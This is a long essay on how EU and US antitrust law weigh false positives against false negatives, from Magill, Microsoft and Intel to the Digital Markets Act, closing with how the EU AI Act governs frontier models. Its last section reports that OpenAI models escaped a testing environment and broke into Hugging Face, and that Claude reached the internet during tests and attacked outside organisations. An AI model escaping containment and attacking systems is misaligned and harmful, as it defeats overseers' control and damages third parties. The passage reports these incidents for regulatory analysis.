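Like US law, EU law normally lets a dominant firm keep its intellectual property to itself. The main exception came from *Magill* (1995), in which broadcasters in Ireland and Northern Ireland had refused to let a publisher print their weekly schedules in a single TV guide. The Court of First Instance (2007) drew its test from this and later cases. A refusal to license is an abuse only if the information is indispensable for competing in a neighbouring market, the refusal would exclude all effective competition there, it would prevent a new product that customers would want, and the firm has no objective justification. The Commission argued in court that this case law did not automatically cover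 trade secrets. But its decision had assumed that Microsoft's protocols were protected intellectual property, so the judges began with the strictest test, the one most favourable to Microsoft.

Microsoft argued that the information was not indispensable, because rivals were still in the market and had five other ways to make their systems work with Windows. The judges agreed with the Commission that rivals' systems had to work with Windows on an equal footing with Microsoft's own servers for those rivals to survive as more than niche suppliers.

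Microsoft also objected that the Commission had found only a "risk" that competition would disappear, when it should have shown a high probability. The court called this complaint "purely one of terminology". It reasoned that the Commission would be too late to protect the remaining competition if it had to wait until rivals were gone or nearly gone. The judges thought early action especially appropriate in this market because network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, would make lost competition difficult to restore.

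The break-even probability depends on how quickly competition returns. Suppose a wrongful order to share would cost society 10 units, and a market without competition costs it 2 units a year. If competition returns by itself after three years, a false negative costs 6 units, and the Commission should act only if the chance of harm is above 10/16, or about 63%. If competition takes fifteen years to return, a false negative costs 30 units and the threshold falls to 10/40, or 25%. Easterbrook would have started nearer 63%, because he expected monopolies to correct themselves, while the Court of First Instance had specific reasons to start nearer 25%.

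The requirement of a new product was harder to meet, because nobody could describe the server software that Microsoft's rivals would have written, whereas the missing product in *Magill* was known. The court accepted instead that the refusal had limited "technical development" by discouraging rivals from adding innovative features. It noted that Sun and Novell had advertised new features when they had been able to connect to earlier versions of Windows. It held only that the Commission's finding was not "manifestly incorrect", without deciding for itself whether innovation had suffered. In practice this made the condition considerably easier to satisfy than in *Magill*.

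### Who had to prove the effect on innovation

Microsoft's main defence was that a duty to share would reduce its own incentive to invest, and that rivals would wait for licences instead of inventing their own technology. A US court would probably have taken this defence more seriously than Microsoft's others.

The Court of First Instance held that although the Commission must prove an abuse, the dominant firm must first raise any justification and support it with evidence. Microsoft had offered only "vague, general and theoretical arguments" that disclosure would reduce its incentive to innovate, and had not said which technologies it would stop developing. The court also had some evidence against Microsoft's claim. Rivals could not copy Windows from the specifications alone, and software companies commonly disclosed such information to make their products more attractive. Microsoft had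 also told the Commission that it had noticed no loss of incentive from its disclosures under its US settlement.

In *Trinko*, by contrast, a general concern that forced sharing discourages investment counted in Verizon's favour without evidence about Verizon's own plans. A firm can always predict that regulation will harm innovation, so a court that accepts the prediction without evidence will permit some harmful refusals to share. But Microsoft's experience is weak evidence of whether forced sharing discourages other firms from investing. The firms most likely to invest less are those that are not yet dominant and now expect to have to share if they succeed, and they were not before the court.

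Microsoft also accused the Commission of inventing a new balancing test. The Commission had written in one sentence of its decision that the gain to innovation across the industry outweighed any loss to Microsoft's incentives, which is how an error-cost analyst would frame the question. The court replied that the Commission had not decided the case by balancing the two effects, since it had rejected Microsoft's evidence about its incentives.

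### The media player, and what Microsoft won

The tying claim raised similar doubts. Customers could not buy Windows without the media player, but they paid nothing extra for it and could also install a competing player. The court held that neither fact mattered. Because the player came with Windows, it was on almost every PC in the world, so PC makers and users had less reason to choose another one. The judges found a "significant risk" that competition would weaken in the near future. The order allowed Microsoft to keep selling the bundled version alongside a version without the player, which limited the harm if the ruling was mistaken.

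The court sided with Microsoft on one point, though it left the fine unchanged. It annulled the Commission's requirement that Microsoft propose an independent trustee to check that the company obeyed the order. The trustee would have had access to Microsoft's documents, premises, employees and source code, at Microsoft's expense and with no time limit. The court held that the Commission could not give a third party powers that it did not have itself, or make a company pay for its own supervision.

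Microsoft did not appeal, but the order proved hard to enforce. The Commission fined the company another €280 million in 2006 and €899 million in 2008 for failing to comply. The General Court later reduced the second fine to €860 million. Justice Scalia had warned in *Trinko* that courts are badly placed to supervise a duty to share, and these disputes suggest that a specialised authority also finds this difficult.

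### The quarrel with Washington

On the day of the judgment, Thomas O. Barnett, the head of the US Department of Justice's antitrust division, warned that the court's standard might harm consumers by "chilling innovation and discouraging competition" (*Assistant Attorney General for Antitrust, Thomas O. Barnett, Issues Statement*, 2007). He was, in effect, worried about false positives. Barnett wrote that US law protects competition rather than competitors, and that it encourages even dominant firms to compete vigorously unless someone can demonstrate harm to consumers.

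The EU's competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, replied two days later. According to Reuters' *EU official lambasts U.S. Justice Dept on Microsoft* (2007), she called it "totally unacceptable" for a US official to criticise an independent court outside his jurisdiction, and said that the Commission did not pass judgment on American rulings. Her reply did not address Barnett's economic argument.

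The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group that favours stronger enforcement, thought the quarrel odd. May (2007), in *European Competition Decision Against Microsoft Causes International Discord*, quotes it as saying that the US and Europe had both found that Microsoft harmed competition, and that "both insisted on interoperability in framing a remedy". Barnett's own department gave this some support when its background note to his statement said that the US settlement, which also required Microsoft to disclose technical information, had benefited consumers.

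Both the US and EU remedies required disclosure, but for different reasons. In the US, disclosure was part of the remedy for other offences, such as restricting PC makers and deceiving Java developers, whereas in the EU the refusal to disclose was itself the offence. The European order also went further. As Microsoft pointed out, the US settlement covered communication between PCs and servers and lasted five years, while the Commission's order also covered communication between servers, had no end date and helped direct competitors.

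Lawyers disagreed about how much the judgment had changed. WilmerHale's *Nothing New under the Sun?* argues that it depended heavily on the facts and made little new law. The defendant was certainly unusual, since it was a near-monopolist that had once shared information, in a market with strong network effects. But later authorities could cite the easier-to-meet version of the new-product condition, and the Commission repeats it in its current guidelines.

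### An authority instead of a jury

Some of the difference between the US and the EU comes from their institutions. The Commission investigates a firm, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine, without a jury. A fine can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover and goes to the EU budget. A rival such as Sun can complain, but it receives none of the money, and the Commission may decline to take up its case.

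Victims can sue for damages in national courts. A 2014 EU directive entitles them to full compensation but forbids awards that exceed their loss, so they cannot win treble damages. Private suits have become more common in Europe but are still much rarer than in the US.

These arrangements make a false positive less harmful. When a US court widens the definition of monopolisation, every injured rival gains a new ground for claiming triple damages, whereas a wider reading of Article 102 mostly benefits an authority that chooses its own cases. The Commission can also close a case without finding an abuse if the firm offers binding commitments. Microsoft ended a second investigation this way in 2009 by promising to show European users a choice of web browsers.

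The same arrangements may make false positives more frequent, because officials who have spent years building a case also help decide whether it is a good one. The main safeguard is the General Court, whose judges hear competition cases regularly and can change the fine. They also give detailed written reasons, so an error in their reasoning is easier to find than an error in a jury's verdict. But they have traditionally deferred to the Commission on complicated economic questions, as the Microsoft judgment shows, and a firm may have to wait years for their decision.

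History probably contributed too, because many dominant firms in European telecoms, rail and energy inherited their positions from state monopolies. These firms could not easily present their market share as a reward for skill, and nobody had much reason to expect new entrants to displace them quickly.

### Erring on the side of prohibition

For a long time, observers had to infer from the EU's cases how it weighed the risk of condemning lawful conduct against the risk of allowing harmful conduct. *Competition Policy for the Digital Era*, a 2019 report written for the Commission by the academics Jacques Crémer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Heike Schweitzer, made an explicit recommendation. It argued that in highly concentrated markets with strong network effects and high barriers to entry, authorities may want to "err on the side of disallowing potentially anti-competitive conducts". The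 dominant firm should then have to prove that its conduct helps competition.

Crémer and his colleagues applied Easterbrook's method to different facts. They limited their recommendation to markets where competitors are unlikely to arrive without intervention, so it does not support a general preference for intervening. They wanted lawmakers and courts to build general knowledge about error costs into legal tests, rather than have officials calculate those costs afresh in every case.

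The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, goes much further. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms connect large numbers of businesses and consumers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. By the end of 2024 it had designated seven companies.

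The Digital Markets Act gives gatekeepers a fixed list of duties, such as not ranking their own products above those of rivals and letting users remove preinstalled apps. Several of the duties resemble the outcomes of earlier Article 102 cases, but to enforce them the Commission does not have to define a market, prove dominance or show that the conduct could exclude anyone. A gatekeeper cannot defend itself by showing that the conduct makes its service cheaper or better. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Act.

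A fixed rule of this kind will inevitably prohibit some harmless conduct. The EU accepted that risk partly because individual cases had taken so long. Almost nine years passed between Sun's complaint and the 2007 judgment. The Act limits false positives mainly by covering few companies, and a company may contest its designation. In 2024 the Commission agreed not to apply the rules to Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, although both had passed the numerical thresholds.

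### Intel and the return of economic evidence

While lawmakers reduced what the Commission had to prove about digital platforms, judges required more proof under Article 102. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion, mostly for giving rebates to computer makers that bought all or nearly all of their main processors from it. EU courts had long treated such loyalty rebates by a dominant firm as unlawful almost automatically, and the General Court upheld the fine on that basis in 2014.

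The Commission had also tested whether the rebates could exclude a competitor as efficient as Intel. Suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips at a list price of €100 and gets 10% off all of them if it buys only from the dominant firm. It needs at least 80 of that firm's chips in any case, so a rival can compete for only 20. If the computer maker buys those 20 elsewhere, it loses the whole €1,000 rebate. To make up that loss, the rival has to take €50 off each chip and sell at €50. If the dominant firm's cost is €60 a chip, an equally efficient rival would lose money.

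The test's result depends heavily on the share of demand that is open to competition. If the rival could compete for 40 chips, it would need to discount each one by only €25 and could sell it for €75 at a profit. In its guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that different estimates of this share can reverse the result.

In 2017 the Court of Justice held that when a firm produces evidence that its rebates could not exclude rivals, the Commission must examine the rebates' size, duration and market coverage. It sent Intel's case back to the General Court, which in 2022 found errors in the Commission's calculations and annulled the whole fine. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024, fifteen years after the original decision. Intel had also paid computer makers to delay or cancel products that used a rival's chips, and in 2023 the Commission fined it €376 million for those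 payments. The General Court later cut this fine to about €237 million.

The *Intel* rulings left part of the burden of proof on the firm, which must still challenge the presumption with evidence before the Commission has to answer it. But the rulings show that EU judges will cancel a very large fine when the economic case is weak, and the General Court has since annulled other major fines over exclusive deals, including one on Google.

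### The 2026 guidelines

The Commission's willingness to risk condemning lawful conduct has both risen and fallen. Its 2008 guidance paper, as White & Case describe it, concentrated on the effects of conduct and on harm to consumers. In draft guidelines in 2024, it proposed presuming that five kinds of conduct, including exclusive contracts and some forms of tying, exclude rivals. Companies and their lawyers criticised the draft heavily. The final guidelines, which replaced the 2008 paper in October 2026, keep a presumption against exclusive dealing but drop the broad system of presumptions.

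They adopt a sliding scale instead. The more likely a kind of conduct generally is to distort competition, the less evidence the Commission needs in the particular case. This resembles the odds form of the error-cost rule, with experience of similar conduct as the starting belief. A firm accused of exclusive dealing can reply, for example, that its contracts were short or covered few customers. If its evidence is good enough, the Commission must prove the effects in full.

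For most other conduct in digital markets, the Commission does not think it has to show that an equally efficient rival would have failed. It cites the Court of Justice's July 2026 ruling on Google's Android system, which held that such a test would make no sense in that case. A new search engine, for instance, may be less efficient because it has fewer users to learn from.

The guidelines set a stricter test for forcing firms to share. If a firm developed something solely for its own use, the Commission must show that access is indispensable and that refusal could eliminate all effective competition from the company asking for it. The Commission cites freedom of contract and incentives to invest, and the US Supreme Court gave similar reasons in *Trinko*.

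But this strict test does not apply if legislation already obliges the firm to share. *Trinko* treated such regulation as a reason for antitrust courts not to intervene, whereas in the EU it makes an antitrust case easier to bring. One of the Commission's examples of a possible abuse is a dominant firm failing to respond promptly to access requests, which is close to what Verizon's accusers alleged.

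Critics still think the guidelines leave too much room for false positives. *Competing Too Well* (Abbott, 2026) objects that they give the Commission "considerable room to decide when vigorous competition has become unlawful exclusion". White & Case find that the bar for proving exclusion remains relatively low, especially for non-price conduct. Freshfields' *European Commission’s new Guidelines for assessing exclusionary abuses of dominance* (2026) concludes that the Commission largely kept its position. All three commented before any decision had been made under the new text, and the guidelines do not bind the EU courts, which forced the Commission to produce better evidence in *Intel*.

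### A difference of degree

Both the US and the EU expect a dominant firm to justify conduct that appears to exclude rivals. In the US, the plaintiff usually has to show harm to competition first. In the EU, the firm tends to have to justify its conduct earlier, and it needs more evidence to succeed. The two systems differ greatly on refusals to share but only slightly on exclusive contracts. In the Google search case, US judges also condemned such contracts without proof that Google would otherwise have lost its monopoly.

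The EU and the US can arrive at similar duties. Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act has required Google to share data about what people search for and click on with rival search engines in Europe. In 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors in the US. The EU did not have to prove that Google had excluded anyone, so it accepted a greater risk of burdening a harmless firm. The US plaintiffs first had to prove their case, which took nearly four years, and Google kept paying for exclusive defaults during that time.

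## Does the evidence show which error costs more in antitrust?

Easterbrook ranked false positives as the costlier error by reasoning about how markets and courts behave, without measuring either cost. Economists have since gathered evidence on parts of the question, such as how long cartels survive and whether mergers that regulators allowed raised prices. Nobody has added up the full cost of either error, so both the US ranking and its opposite are still assumptions.

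US officials have changed their position on which error costs more without waiting for new evidence. In a 2008 report, as Devlin and Jacobs recount, the Justice Department proposed acting against a dominant firm only when the harm from its conduct was substantially out of proportion to the benefit. The department wanted this margin because it thought enforcers and courts were so prone to error. The FTC strongly disagreed and did not join the report. In 2009, after a change of administration, the new head of the antitrust division withdrew the report.

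### What the critics dispute

Herbert Hovenkamp, whose treatise the D.C. Circuit quoted in *Microsoft*, thinks the ranking rests on outdated economics. In *Antitrust Error Costs* (2022), he traces it to George Stigler and Milton Friedman, who argued in the 1940s and 1950s that competition nearly always prevails unless the government restrains it. By the 1980s, economists who studied industries were abandoning this view for models of imperfect competition, which they found easier to test. Hovenkamp believes the ranking survives mainly because it suits firms that profit from weak enforcement. Even if the theory behind it is old and its supporters are self-interested, the ranking could still be correct.

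Baker challenges the premises one at a time. He points out that most of the near-monopolies often cited as evidence that markets correct themselves, such as General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox, stayed dominant for decades before they faded. Monopolists can also block the new competitors that are supposed to correct the market. The *Lorain Journal*, a newspaper with a local monopoly, obstructed a new radio station, and Visa and MasterCard barred banks from issuing rival cards with innovative features.

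Baker also thinks conservatives doubt judges selectively. They say courts cannot tell harmful exclusion from vigorous competition, yet they trust the same courts to judge agreements between competitors, which can also have good and bad effects.

Devlin and Jacobs, who object to applying one ranking of the two errors to every kind of conduct, add that a wrongful ban may cost less than it seems to. A firm that cannot use the best practice will use the next best. If the banned practice would have saved $10 a unit and the substitute saves $8, society loses $2 a unit. They would worry less about false positives in cases that government agencies bring, but they remain very suspicious of private plaintiffs.

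### The case for the US ranking

In *The Easterbrook Theorem*, Wright and Mungan argue that direct evidence is "scarce" but supports Easterbrook. They begin with how often each error occurs. Most accusations against digital monopolists concern vertical arrangements, which are deals between firms at different stages of production, such as a manufacturer and a shop. Economists have studied these arrangements for decades and found much more evidence of benefit than of harm. Baker cites a survey of 12 studies that found most of the arrangements helped consumers or did not hurt them.

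Baker replies that the cases in court are not a random sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 exclusive contracts are harmful, and officials and rivals challenge 30 harmful ones and 30 harmless ones. Half of the challenged contracts are then harmful, compared with one in 20 of all the contracts. Wright and Mungan expect challenges to be less accurate than in this example, because the prospect of triple damages makes even weak claims worth bringing.

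They also argue that a false positive spreads further, because a ruling that wrongly clears one firm leaves plaintiffs free to sue others. But lenient rulings can spread too. In "pay-for-delay" deals, the maker of a branded drug pays a rival to drop its challenge to the patent and keep its cheaper version off the market for a time. Baker notes that lower courts largely protected these deals for about a decade, until the Supreme Court rejected their approach in 2013. The FTC counted 28 potential pay-for-delay deals in one year and estimated that these deals cost consumers about $3.5 billion annually.

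### Does innovation strengthen the case?

Manne argues that innovation makes false positives both more likely and more costly. They are more likely because, as Easterbrook argued, courts misread unfamiliar practices, and more costly because a wrongful penalty may also discourage later inventions. Manne and Wright (2010), in *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust*, support the first claim with history. Economists have repeatedly explained new business practices as monopolistic, courts have been similarly hostile, and later research has found that the practices had benefits.

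Wright and Mungan give the recent example of the chip designer Qualcomm. A trial judge ruled in 2019 that its licensing practices were illegal, and an appeals court unanimously reversed the decision the next year. If the trial judge was wrong, the ruling was a false positive against a novel business model, though the courts corrected it quickly.

Courts have condemned some practices and later accepted them, but a history of those practices will contain only false positives. It leaves out false negatives such as pay-for-delay, which courts allowed before they condemned it.

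The argument about cost depends on whether innovation raises the cost of false positives more than the cost of false negatives. Tripling only the cost of a false positive would raise the break-even probability from 50% to 75%, but tripling both costs would leave it at 50%. A false negative can also destroy innovation, as when a monopolist shuts out a rival that has a new technology. Baker cites evidence that competition is commonly a stronger spur to innovation than the extra profit a monopoly could earn from an invention.

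To show how much is at stake in digital markets, Wright and Mungan cite estimates that the median consumer gets about $17,500 of value a year from search engines, and that Uber's basic service gave its US customers $6.76 billion of value in 2015. These figures measure what consumers would lose if the products disappeared. A mistaken order to change a default contract or share some data would cost them only a small part of that.

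### Which disagreements are about facts

Most of the dispute is about facts that could in principle be measured, such as how often a given practice is harmful, how often courts misjudge it, how long monopolies and bad precedents last, and how many firms give up useful conduct out of fear. The main exception is whether to count a firm's gains as well as its customers' losses, which no measurement can settle.

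### How long do monopolies and bad precedents last?

Easterbrook asserted that cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up markets, "rarely last five years". Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow tested this with 81 international cartels that US or EU authorities had convicted since 1990. Baker reports that these cartels lasted more than eight years on average, with a median of seven. More than a quarter lasted at least a decade, and a tenth lasted 17 years or more. Antitrust enforcement ended 80% of them, so many would probably have lasted longer without it.

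These figures contradict Easterbrook's estimate, but they come from cartels that authorities caught and provide little direct evidence about single dominant firms. Dennis Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* (1986) followed nearly 600 large US manufacturers from 1950 to 1972. Unusually high profits tended to fall towards the average, but some firms' profits never reached it. The data could not show whether those firms were protected from competition or better run.

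Mistaken precedents vary as much as monopolies do in how long they last. *Dr. Miles*, the ban on minimum retail prices, survived for 96 years, but after eight years the Supreme Court let manufacturers avoid it by announcing their prices in advance and refusing to supply any shop that charged less. *Schwinn*, a 1967 ruling against limits on where and to whom dealers could resell goods, lasted ten years. Baker concludes that bad precedents do not generally outlive market power. Wright and Mungan reply that courts correct themselves poorly, citing how long it took to overturn *Dr. Miles*.

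Even if we knew exactly how long each error lasts, we could not tell which costs more. Suppose a mistaken precedent lasts ten years and stops 50 firms from using a practice worth $1 million a year to each. It costs $500 million, more than the $300 million cost of a monopoly that takes $10 million a year from society for thirty years. But if the firms find substitutes that recover 80% of the benefit, the precedent costs only $100 million, less than the monopoly. Nobody has good estimates of how many firms a precedent deters or how good their substitutes are.

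### Benefits that never happen

These estimates are missing because of a selection problem. Researchers can measure a price increase that follows a merger a regulator permitted, but they can't observe the lower prices that a blocked merger would have produced. The economist Michael Salinger, whom Wright and Mungan quote, says that false positives are "inherently hard to observe" because they include things firms never do for fear of liability.

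If regulators make ten errors of each kind, and researchers detect six of the false negatives but only one of the false positives, false negatives will look six times as common in the published record. A long list of harmful mergers and cartels therefore cannot prove that regulators are too lenient. But the difficulty of detecting false positives is not evidence that they are common.

Harm can also be hidden. Baker observes that firms have reason to disguise anticompetitive conduct. The economist Fiona Scott Morton suspects that the firms most willing to share data with researchers are those using a practice for good reasons. Firms may also avoid the most harmful versions of a practice that is already risky under antitrust law. Research done under such a rule may find little harm because the rule deters it, so it cannot show that repealing the rule would be safe.

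Researchers can get around this last problem when a change in the law lets them compare places with different rules. When the Supreme Court overruled *Dr. Miles* in 2007, some states kept a strict ban on minimum retail prices under their own laws. Alexander MacKay and David Smith compared nine of these states with 15 that were likely to judge such prices case by case. Their study, as described by Baker, used consumer purchases in more than 1,000 product categories. Where prices changed, they were usually higher in the lenient states, and the quantities sold were usually lower.

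Better service could have explained the higher prices, but it should also have attracted more buyers. The results suggest that the lenient rule harmed consumers on balance, contrary to what many economists had expected. However, the study did not systematically establish which manufacturers had set minimum prices, and Joshua Wright, who co-wrote *The Easterbrook Theorem*, was among those who questioned how much it proved. The study is still one of the few tests that compare a lenient rule with a strict one.

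### Grading merger decisions

Mergers provide more data than monopolisation cases because regulators decide so many of them. Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken (2010) examined five US mergers in consumer products, including motor oil and breakfast cereal. They chose deals that seemed close to the line between approval and challenge. Four of the five raised prices, generally by about 3% to 7%. If regulators were too strict, most deals near the line would probably be harmless. But five mergers are a small sample, and the study could not show what would have happened if regulators had allowed the mergers they blocked.

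John Kwoka combined many such studies in a 2015 book and concluded that US agencies had let through too many harmful mergers. Michael Vita and David Osinski, two FTC economists, replied that the studies were too few and came from too narrow a range of industries to support his conclusion. Wright and Mungan side with Vita and Osinski, while Hovenkamp thinks the evidence against US merger policy is growing.

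In *The Political Economy of European Merger Control*, Duso, Neven and Röller (2007) looked for both errors in 167 mergers that the European Commission reviewed between 1990 and 2002. They judged each merger by how the share prices of the merging firms' competitors moved when the companies announced the deal.

If a merger mainly reduces competition, prices rise and competitors profit. If it mainly makes the merging firms more efficient, competitors lose customers to them. Duso and his colleagues therefore treated a merger as harmful if competitors' share prices rose and as beneficial if they fell. They counted a false positive when the Commission blocked a beneficial merger or demanded changes to it, and a false negative when it cleared a harmful one without conditions. Because the share price changes reflected investors' forecasts from before the decision, the researchers could classify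 blocked mergers as well as permitted ones.

The Commission made both kinds of error. Duso wrote in a summary for the economics website VoxEU that the Commission erred especially by allowing anticompetitive mergers, which is surprising for an authority with a reputation for fearing false negatives. The researchers found that the errors were related to the industry, the firms' home countries, the market definition and the Commission's procedures, but found no significant evidence that lobbying explained them.

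In a follow-up study, Duso, Klaus Gugler and Burcin Yurtoglu found that blocking a harmful merger removed all the gains that investors had expected from reduced competition. On average, remedies such as making the firms sell part of the business did not. Remedies worked fairly well when the Commission imposed them early and the concerns were mild. So a regulator can correctly identify a harmful merger and still fail to prevent the harm.

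Share prices are an imperfect guide to who was right. Investors may misjudge a deal, and competitors' shares may rise because investors expect another takeover in the industry. A merger that helps a firm exclude its rivals harms both competitors and consumers, but the method would class it as beneficial because competitors' shares fall. Exclusion is the main concern in cases against dominant firms, so the results are better evidence about mergers than about conduct like Microsoft's.

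### Was the case against Microsoft a mistake?

George Bittlingmayer and Thomas Hazlett used share prices to judge the US actions against Microsoft in the 1990s. If Microsoft was suppressing competition, news of enforcement should have raised the share prices of other computer companies. Wright and Mungan report that enforcement instead lowered share prices across the whole sector, which is consistent with a false positive. But many computer companies sold products that worked with Windows, so their shares could fall along with Microsoft's even if the government was right.

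*Leveraging Monopoly Power by Degrading Interoperability* (Genakos, Kühn and Van Reenen, 2017) examined the central claim in the European case, that Microsoft made rivals' server software work badly with Windows. In a 1997 email, Bill Gates wrote of using new protocols to "lock out Sun and Oracle specifically". But executives often talk this way, and some economists doubted that the strategy made sense. Good servers make PCs more useful, so a company with a monopoly over PC software might be expected to welcome them and profit by charging more for Windows.

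The researchers answered that customers who need servers tend to be less sensitive to the price of PCs. A company that controlled both PC and server software could therefore sell Windows cheaply to attract price-sensitive customers and charge the others more for server software. Competition in server software prevents this, which gives the company a reason to weaken its rivals.

Making rival servers less compatible is profitable for Microsoft only if it gains more profit on server software than it loses on Windows for PCs. Suppose Microsoft earns $40 on each copy of Windows for PCs and $400 on each copy of its server software. If the strategy wins it 1,000 server sales but loses it 5,000 PC sales, it gains $400,000 and loses $200,000. If it lost more than 10,000 PC sales for the same server gain, it would lose money overall.

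Genakos and his colleagues estimated the real quantities from quarterly US data on PC and server sales from 1996 to 2001, allowing for how other companies would adjust their prices. They found that Microsoft had a strong incentive to reduce compatibility, especially around the turn of the century. This makes it less likely that the Commission's case was a false positive, because it counters the objection that Microsoft had nothing to gain.

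Showing that Microsoft had an incentive does not prove that it acted on it, and Genakos and colleagues say that their method cannot show how much of the change in market shares came from reduced compatibility. Kühn and Van Reenen had also worked as consultants for Sun, the original complainant. The study did not measure whether the order to share information discouraged other firms from investing, the effect Barnett had warned about in 2007.

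## Do EU and US rules for frontier AI repeat the antitrust pattern?

Lawmakers in the EU and the US wrote their rules for frontier AI with even less evidence about error costs than antitrust courts have. The rules as written resemble the antitrust pattern. The European Commission can order a developer to change or withdraw a model before it has hurt anyone, while California and New York mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing about safety. Enforcement fits the pattern less well. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had done no more than send questions to the two developers whose models had broken into other organisations' computers.

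### Who must do what under the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for the danger that the most capable models could do large-scale harm. A Commission press release, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission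 within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Digital Markets Act treats gatekeepers in much the same way.

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even without evidence that the particular model is dangerous. A developer that skips the assessment breaks the law even if its model is harmless, so acting against it could be a false positive. But the mistake would do little harm if the developer only had to carry out the missing assessment.

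The Act describes these duties in general terms. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter commits a developer to write a safety framework, to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and to send a report on each new model, by the time of release, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers choose their own risk limits but must justify them, and the AI Office can object.

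Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A developer that follows the Code is therefore unlikely to face a surprise penalty, but signing does not protect it if its practices prove unsafe.

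### How much evidence the Commission needs

The Commission's powers over developers run from asking questions to taking a model off the market, and each has its own condition.

| Power | Condition |
|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel has "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission states its legal basis and purpose |
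| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Order to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Urgent interim order | Risk of serious damage, and a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act |
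| Fine (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The scientific panel consists of independent experts, most of them academics. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert allows the Commission to use its other powers but does not oblige it to (RGPD, *Article 90*).

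None of these conditions requires the Commission to prove that a model will probably cause harm. The break-even formula makes this easy to defend for the milder powers. Suppose an unnecessary information request does 1 unit of harm to society, and a necessary one leads to changes that prevent 10. The request is worthwhile if the chance that the model will cause harm is above 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose also that withdrawing a safe model does 50 units of harm and withdrawing a dangerous one prevents 100. The threshold is then 50/150, or about 33%. A regulator that can start with information requests and escalate can therefore require less evidence for a request than for a withdrawal.

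The wording of the European Commission's *Article 93* only partly follows this logic. The Commission needs an evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern before it can order a developer to reduce a risk, but the clause on restricting or withdrawing a model has no such condition. On a literal reading, the harsher measure could require less evidence, which would reverse the sliding scale that US judges applied to Microsoft and Google. EU courts would probably reject that reading, because the general principle of proportionality forbids the Commission from using a harsh measure where a milder one would work.

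The Commission can act even faster under the procedural rules it adopted in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. They allow it to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the matter is urgent and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The wording closely follows the Commission's power to order interim measures in competition cases, except that the threatened damage there must be "serious and irreparable", while for AI it need only be serious. The Commission went 18 years without using the older power before 2019, when it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to suspend certain contract terms.

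Under the same rules, the Commission may ask for a model's source code and weights (the numbers that training produces and determine how the model behaves) for its evaluations, along with any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. This should reduce both kinds of error, because the regulator can run its own tests instead of having to either trust or ignore the developer's.

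As in competition cases, the Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine itself. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

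Together, these rules risk more false positives than US antitrust law does. They let the Commission act on a suspicion or a first impression, and they require the developer to produce most of the evidence. But the developer can still release a model without permission, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the AI Office has finished reading the report on it.

### Questions about the summer's break-ins

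Security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models were the first test of the Commission's enforcement powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations.

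On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

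OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. The scientific panel, whose alerts can trigger an investigation, was looking at the same problem and held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's website.

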